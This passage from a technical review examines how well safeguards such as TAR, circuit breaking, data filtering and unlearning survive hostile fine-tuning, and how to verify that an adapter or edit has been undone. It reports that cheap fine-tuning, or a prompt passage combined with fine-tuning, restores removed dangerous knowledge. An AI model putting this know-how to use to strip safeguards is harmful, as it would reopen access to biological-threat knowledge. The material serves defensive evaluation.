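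These methods have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result in tests by other teams was several hundred. *TamperBench* also tested 21 open models under nine attacks and found that current defences added after pretraining largely fail.

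O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that two other teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR themselves because it is expensive and hard to get right. They did test circuit breaking, which trains adapters to turn activations for harmful text away from their usual direction. Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly lost its effect when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

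### Leaving dangerous data out of pretraining

A developer can also keep a model from learning the knowledge by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter looked for listed terms and removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Another filter, which also used a small classifier, took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities on their tests.

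The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Training on Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of the subject at all, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

The computing needed to overcome that resistance is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of that size costs about $50. They also tested filtering by removing all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

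The harder part for an attacker may be finding suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to make. Finding data is less of an obstacle when the removed data is public, as protein sequences often are.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence tested. Filtering seems less useful against general behaviour such as toxic writing, which doesn't depend on specific facts.

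In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train the model to make some of the removed documents less probable. They take one such step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, which adds about 2 per cent to the number of steps. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. The next table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering hides individual medical terms and passages instead of removing whole documents.

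| Model size | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the retraining needed for recovery by 20 in the largest model, while unlearning afterwards with RMU increased it by less than half. The advantage of suppression grew with model size. But that retraining took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data, so a determined user could reverse the change. On medical test questions, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, because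 the two teams define recovery differently.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering the training data can't help a model that has already been trained. For such models, Lee and colleagues propose unlearning the unwanted knowledge first and then distilling the model, which means training a new model to reproduce its outputs. The new model learns to behave like the old one without copying the weights that still hold the suppressed knowledge. In their tests on small models, the new model often took nearly as long to relearn the unwanted skill as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

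Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights θ with random noise N:

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The method then trains the damaged model to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged one. β scales the noise, and α sets how much of each weight's old value to remove. With α = 0.2, each weight keeps 80 per cent of its old value, so repair is fairly quick but more of the hidden knowledge survives. Raising α to 0.8 makes the model harder to retrain on the unwanted skill, but repair takes longer.

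At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted attacks of up to 500 steps as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute as the retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model. UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP questions, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent, and other methods balanced safety and ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a very short repair phase. No other team seems to have published a test of UNDO, and developers' own results have poorly predicted how well other safeguards last.

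Even 60 per cent of a full training run is far too much for each deletion request. Distillation makes more sense when a company is about to distil a smaller model anyway and can unlearn many people's data first.

### The cost of resisting change

A safeguard that resists an attacker's fine-tuning will also resist a legitimate user's if both train on the same subject. A hospital that fine-tunes one of Glarou and Jaggi's models on medical papers would be doing the same thing as their attacker. Safeguards can also make a model worse at neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.44 higher with filtering, and 0.59 higher with both filtering and suppression, than with neither.

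Lasting changes are also harder to correct. If a filter removes useful medical advice by mistake, the developer has to teach the model that material later, and a safeguard that resists later training will slow this down. The durability of MALMEN's edits helps when an operator corrects an error, but it also makes a false edit planted by an intruder harder to undo.

Most personalization has little to do with dangerous knowledge. Filtering out information about biological threats shouldn't affect an adapter that learns someone's taste in films or style of email, so filtering is probably the safeguard that interferes least with personalization. A defence that makes the weights hard to train for any purpose would be much worse for users. There seem to be no published tests of private adapters on tamper-resistant models, so it is unknown how much tamper resistance hinders personalization.

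A provider that keeps its weights private can avoid part of this conflict by supplying knowledge through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive material out of the model and letting trusted users consult it in a separate database. The provider can then withdraw one person's access without changing the model.

### Who controls the weights

How much a safeguard has to withstand depends on who can train the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model and change it. Users can personalize it without sending their history to a company, and keep a copy of the base model to return to. Researchers can also check a developer's claims about unlearning.

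After releasing a model's weights, the developer can't recall copies or stop anyone from removing a safeguard, so only safety changes that survive retraining offer much protection. Few developers report whether their safeguards survive it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open model whose developer has published results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

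With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends data to a provider, which trains the model and runs it without releasing the weights. The provider can reject harmful data, test the trained model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it later. It has to test the model even after screening the data, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals and revive unlearned knowledge. Users have to trust the provider with their history and take its word that it has deleted their data. They may also lose their personalization when the provider retires a model.

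A provider could also require each user's update to be a separate adapter, which it would inspect before attaching to its own base model. It could ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter to see whether refusals weaken or removed knowledge returns. If a problem appears later, the provider can detach that adapter without affecting other users. If the base weights were public, people could train these adapters at home and share the adapter without sharing the history used to train it.

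Inspecting adapters also has limits. An adapter can contain phrases from the user's records, so handing it over can expose them. A short test can miss bad behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, and testing millions of adapters would be expensive. If the base weights are public, someone whose adapter fails inspection can run it elsewhere. If they are private, users have to train on the provider's machines, which removes most of the privacy advantage over hosted fine-tuning.

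Separate adapters on a base model that the provider controls still seem the best compromise for a personal assistant. The provider can keep its safeguards in the base weights, where no user's training can overwrite them. This doesn't protect models whose weights are already public. For those, the method with the best evidence is leaving the data out of pretraining.

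## Checking that an update has been undone

The evidence needed to sign off a removal depends on what the operator promised. Comparing the weights is enough to check a promise of exact restoration. To check that the model's earlier behaviour has returned, a tester has to prompt it and sample its answers. A promise to erase a person's data also covers stored copies and any shared weights that learned from the data, so checking it requires a record of what the operator trained on that data. Tests for leftover traces can show that the record is wrong, but they can't replace it.

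Even a perfect removal can fail a check that relies on the wrong kind of evidence. This happened in 11 to 18 per cent of Schneider and colleagues' output checks, most likely because of random sampling. The tester should also set the prompts and pass marks before seeing any results, as Rane (2026) did in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, a study of what adapters reveal about their training data.

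### Comparing the weights

If the checksum of the restored file matches the one recorded before the update, the stored weights are the originals. A mismatch is less conclusive, because saving the same weights in a different format also changes the checksum. In that case, the tester can load the original and restored weights and find the largest absolute difference in each matrix, which must be zero for every matrix if the restoration is exact. The average difference over the whole model is a much less sensitive measure, because an edit to one matrix of GPT-J changes only about 1 per cent of the weights.

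The file on disk may differ from what a server is running, so the tester also has to check the loaded weights, attached adapters and caches. To confirm the result, the tester can compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model on a few hundred fixed prompts. Both models should run on the same hardware with the same settings, because a different order of calculations can slightly change the probabilities. The tester should also run this comparison before the deletion, with the adapter attached, to make sure that it detects the adapter's effect.

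### Comparing behaviour

If the original model still exists, or the operator recorded its outputs, the tester compares both models on the same prompts:

- **Target prompt:** the old answer should return with roughly its old probability.
- **Paraphrases:** the old answer should return wherever the original model gave it.
- **Neighbouring facts:** the answers should match the original's, including its mistakes.
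- **General ability:** perplexity and scores on unrelated tasks, including following instructions, should stay close to the original's.
- **Refusals:** the model should decline the same harmful requests and still answer harmless ones with alarming wording.

The tester should compare results prompt by prompt, so that gains on some prompts can't cancel out losses on others. For a reversed edit, the tester should also report separately how often the old answer returned and how often the edited one remained, because Youssef and colleagues found that some answers match neither.

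Statistical significance is a poor criterion for deciding whether an update has been undone. Caddeo and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL's perplexity after MEMIT edits and after their reversal. The difference was highly significant (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸), although the median perplexity after reversal was only 0.015 per cent above the original. In a small sample, a serious change can fail to reach significance. It is better to decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, then test whether the actual change is smaller.

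That margin has to allow for ordinary variation between models. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, set a limit in advance on how far two models' answers could diverge and still count as equivalent. Models with the same training history but different random seeds diverged by more than this limit.

If the original model is unavailable, the tester can compare the repaired model with unmodified models that have the same architecture and similar training. Suppose five such models get between 71 and 75 per cent of the neighbouring facts right. A repaired model that scores 74 per cent looks normal, while one that scores 60 per cent is probably damaged. This comparison can't show that the repaired model gives the same answers as it did before the update, because even unmodified models disagree about individual facts.

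### Worst cases and sample size

Averages hide rare failures. In Caddeo and colleagues' tests, 4 ROME edits in 1,000 ruined their models, yet the 95th percentile of perplexity after the edits to GPT-2 XL was only 0.04 per cent above the original. The tester should report the median, the number of failures, the worst result and the prompt or edit that caused it.

A test with no failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

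p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a test of 300 prompts finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. With 3,000 prompts it is about 0.1 per cent. If an editing method ruins 4 models in 1,000, a test of 300 edits has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). A single failure in 300 prompts raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and a test planned to allow one failure needs about 473 prompts to keep it at 1 per cent. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample, so passing a test of ordinary requests is little evidence of how the model will handle requests written to trick it.

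Paraphrases of one prompt are not independent. After a ROME edit, questions that name the same subject produce nearly the same key, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of paraphrases per fact and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 facts, 10 paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth only about 55 independent ones. A clean result then allows a failure rate of about 5 per cent. If the paraphrases always agree, the prompts are worth 30 and the limit is almost 10 per cent.

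Rane's results show how much it can matter whether adapters trained on the same dataset are treated as independent. The study used 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two for each of 18 datasets, and tried to identify the subject of the training data from statistics of the weights. Guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time. Treating the 36 results as independent gave a 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy of 25 to 58 per cent. Grouping the two adapters from each dataset widened the interval to 19 to 64 per cent, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

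### Relearning speed

A model that has only suppressed a fact may learn it again faster than a model that never knew it. To measure this for individual facts, Zhou wrote 576 invented facts and reserved 192 for the final test. For each fact, some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the correct fact, others saw the same names and answers equally often but never the fact itself, and the rest learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones.

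Zhou then retrained the copies on the correct facts and tracked the log-odds of the right answer,

L = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is its probability relative to the eight possible answers. Copies that had once learned a fact gained more than those that had only seen its parts. Averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 training steps, the extra gain was 0.177, which corresponds to about 19 per cent higher odds. It was clearly above zero for all three random seeds. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage (−0.002), so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. Zhou estimates that having learned a fact before cut the training steps needed to restore it by about 18 per cent.

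Before retraining, the copies that had learned the facts still slightly favoured the right answers, but their advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this. The effect is too small to measure on one fact. With 192 facts, the uncertainty in the most precise run was about ±0.09, and it would be roughly 14 times as large for a single fact. An operator can test a reversal method this way by making and reversing a few hundred edits with it, then comparing how easily the model relearns them with how easily an unedited model learns them.

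Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage for whole skills. Besides their experiment with Korean, they took a model that could multiply and divide and trained it to imitate one that couldn't. It relearned arithmetic quickly. A model trained from random weights on the same outputs learned arithmetic about as slowly as the one that had never had the skill. They repeated the retraining at several learning rates and used the fastest recovery. A tester should do the same, because a badly chosen rate can make any model seem resistant to relearning.

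Other details of the test can also mislead:

- **Starting accuracy:** *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that gains are hard to compare between models that start at different levels, and compares versions with nearly equal accuracy.
- **General damage:** *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts at unlearning. Two that still worked well regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the forgotten subjects, while some others regained little because they had already collapsed.
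- **Training text:** The test should include text in the removed data's format, which mattered more than its topic for all three unlearning methods in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.
- **Length:** In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model retrained on two of five topics answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

The result can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the unwanted images. On handwritten digits, all the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained one, but on faces they all recovered more. A good result on one dataset is therefore only weak evidence that the same method will do well on another.

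If a model relearns no faster than the control, the test rules out only an advantage larger than its margin of error, and only for the training text and settings used. Small tests rule out very little. For example, one test in *Unlearning That Lasts* found no correct answers to 18 held-out questions, which is still consistent with a true rate of 15 per cent correct. The paper also rechecked its model at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, which is sensible for any service that quantizes its models.

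### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict texts they trained on better than similar new ones. For an adapter, the base model provides a useful comparison:

score(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x),

where L is the loss on text x. A high score means that the adapter made the text much easier to predict.

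*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks on LoRA-tuned versions of three models. Each test compared 512 training texts with 512 texts chosen at random from the same collection but not used in training. The paper measured success by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

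After three passes over the data, the best attacks on Llama-2-7B reached an AUC of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for chat conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions. Using the base model for comparison had raised the medical AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. After ten passes, the best attacks had AUCs close to 1. For news articles, the AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.597 when the adapter covered only the query, key and value matrices instead of all the main matrices. OPPU adapters, which cover the query and value matrices, may therefore leak less, although nobody seems to have tested this on one person's history.

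The comparison texts for a private adapter should come from the same person and period as the training texts. If they come from other people, the attack may only be detecting the user's style. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that apparent success against pretrained models often reflects such differences between the two sets of texts.

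The tester should run the attack both before and after the deletion, because an AUC of 0.5 afterwards means little if the attack also scored 0.5 with the adapter attached. The AUC is also less precise when there are fewer texts. With 512 on each side, chance alone gives an AUC between about 0.465 and 0.535 in 95 per cent of tests. With 60 on each side, the range is about 0.40 to 0.60, so a test on a user with few records can miss a moderate leak.

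An AUC far below 0.5 is also a bad sign, because an attacker could identify the removed texts by looking for ones that the model predicts unusually badly. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) scores leakage relative to a model retrained without the unwanted data. Zero is the target, and positive scores mean the model has forgotten too much. One unlearning method scored +44 on Llama-3.1-8B.

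When the operator has properly detached an adapter, L_adapted equals L_base and every score is zero, apart from tiny numerical differences. Any larger score means something is still attached. This check doesn't work for a shared task adapter that learned from the user's records, because the user's data may have influenced both models being compared. To test a shared adapter, the tester needs the model from before the shared training for comparison. Even then, a negative result shows only that the chosen attack failed on the chosen texts.

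### Traces in activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer. They converted these differences into likely words and used them as steering vectors. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

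The researchers then had GPT-5 try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. It identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models when given the activation results and up to five test prompts, and for 39 per cent when given up to 50 prompts but no activation results. It recovered substantial details of the training for 30 per cent of the models with the activation results and 1 per cent without them.

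Traces can show up in ordinary answers too. Rane gave the 36 adapted models 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." A simple classifier predicted which of five fields, such as medicine or computer code, each model's training data came from. It was right for 61 per cent of the models using their activations and 64 per cent using their generated text, without having seen other adapters trained on the same dataset. Someone with no access to the weights might therefore be able to tell what kind of data an adapter was trained on.

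However, a model can retain what it learned without leaving a readable trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed training data for false facts with an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the subject, although the models had still absorbed the false facts to some extent. A negative result is therefore weak evidence of erasure, especially after varied training. The researchers also didn't test reversed edits. A detached adapter is simpler to check, because all the activation differences should be zero.

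### An illustrative acceptance table

Operators should adapt the example thresholds below to the model and the harm a failure could cause. In the first case, a service promised to delete a user's private adapter and return to the exact base model. Identical weights give the same answers, so the service does not need to test neighbouring facts and refusals separately.

| Check for the deleted adapter | Pass if | Reason |
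|---|---|---|
| Training records | No shared weights learned from the user's data | Detaching an adapter leaves shared weights unchanged |
| Stored data | No history, adapter, merged copy, cache or backup remains | Any of these could preserve or restore the data |
| Base weights | Every matrix matches the reference exactly | The service promised exact restoration |
| 300 fixed prompts | Probabilities differ no more than between two runs of the base model | The server may be running something other than the checked files |
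| Same prompts before deletion | The check above fails with the adapter attached | This proves that the check can detect the adapter |
| Membership scores | Zero for every record, within normal run-to-run differences | A larger score means that something is still attached |

In the second case, an operator used MEMIT to reverse a false fact and promised only to restore the model's behaviour. The old weights are gone, but the operator recorded the original model's probabilities on all the test prompts.

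| Check for the reversed edit | Pass if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | The old answer ranks first, within 0.05 of its recorded probability | A reverse edit can make the old answer too strong |
| 20 paraphrases | All top answers match the original's | The results are related, so they don't support a failure rate |
| 300 neighbouring facts about different subjects | No top answer changes if it originally led by more than 0.1 | A clean result limits such changes to about 1 per cent |
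| 3,000 varied ordinary prompts | KL divergence stays below 0.1 on every prompt | A clean result limits larger changes to about 0.1 per cent |
| Perplexity on 1,000 sentences | It rises by no more than 0.5 per cent | This was the largest rise after Caddeo and colleagues' MEMIT reversals |
| Unrelated tasks | Scores stay within one point of the original's | Perplexity can miss the loss of a skill |
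| 300 harmful and 300 alarming but harmless requests | The model refuses exactly the same ones as before | The edit may have made refusals weaker or too frequent |
| Relearning the false fact | No pass mark | One fact gives too noisy a result, and the promise covers only behaviour |

If one neighbouring fact changes, the reversal fails this test. Repeating the test with new prompts until one run shows no changes would make the 1 per cent limit meaningless. Another reverse edit might fix the changed fact, but it could cause damage elsewhere, so the operator would have to repeat every check.
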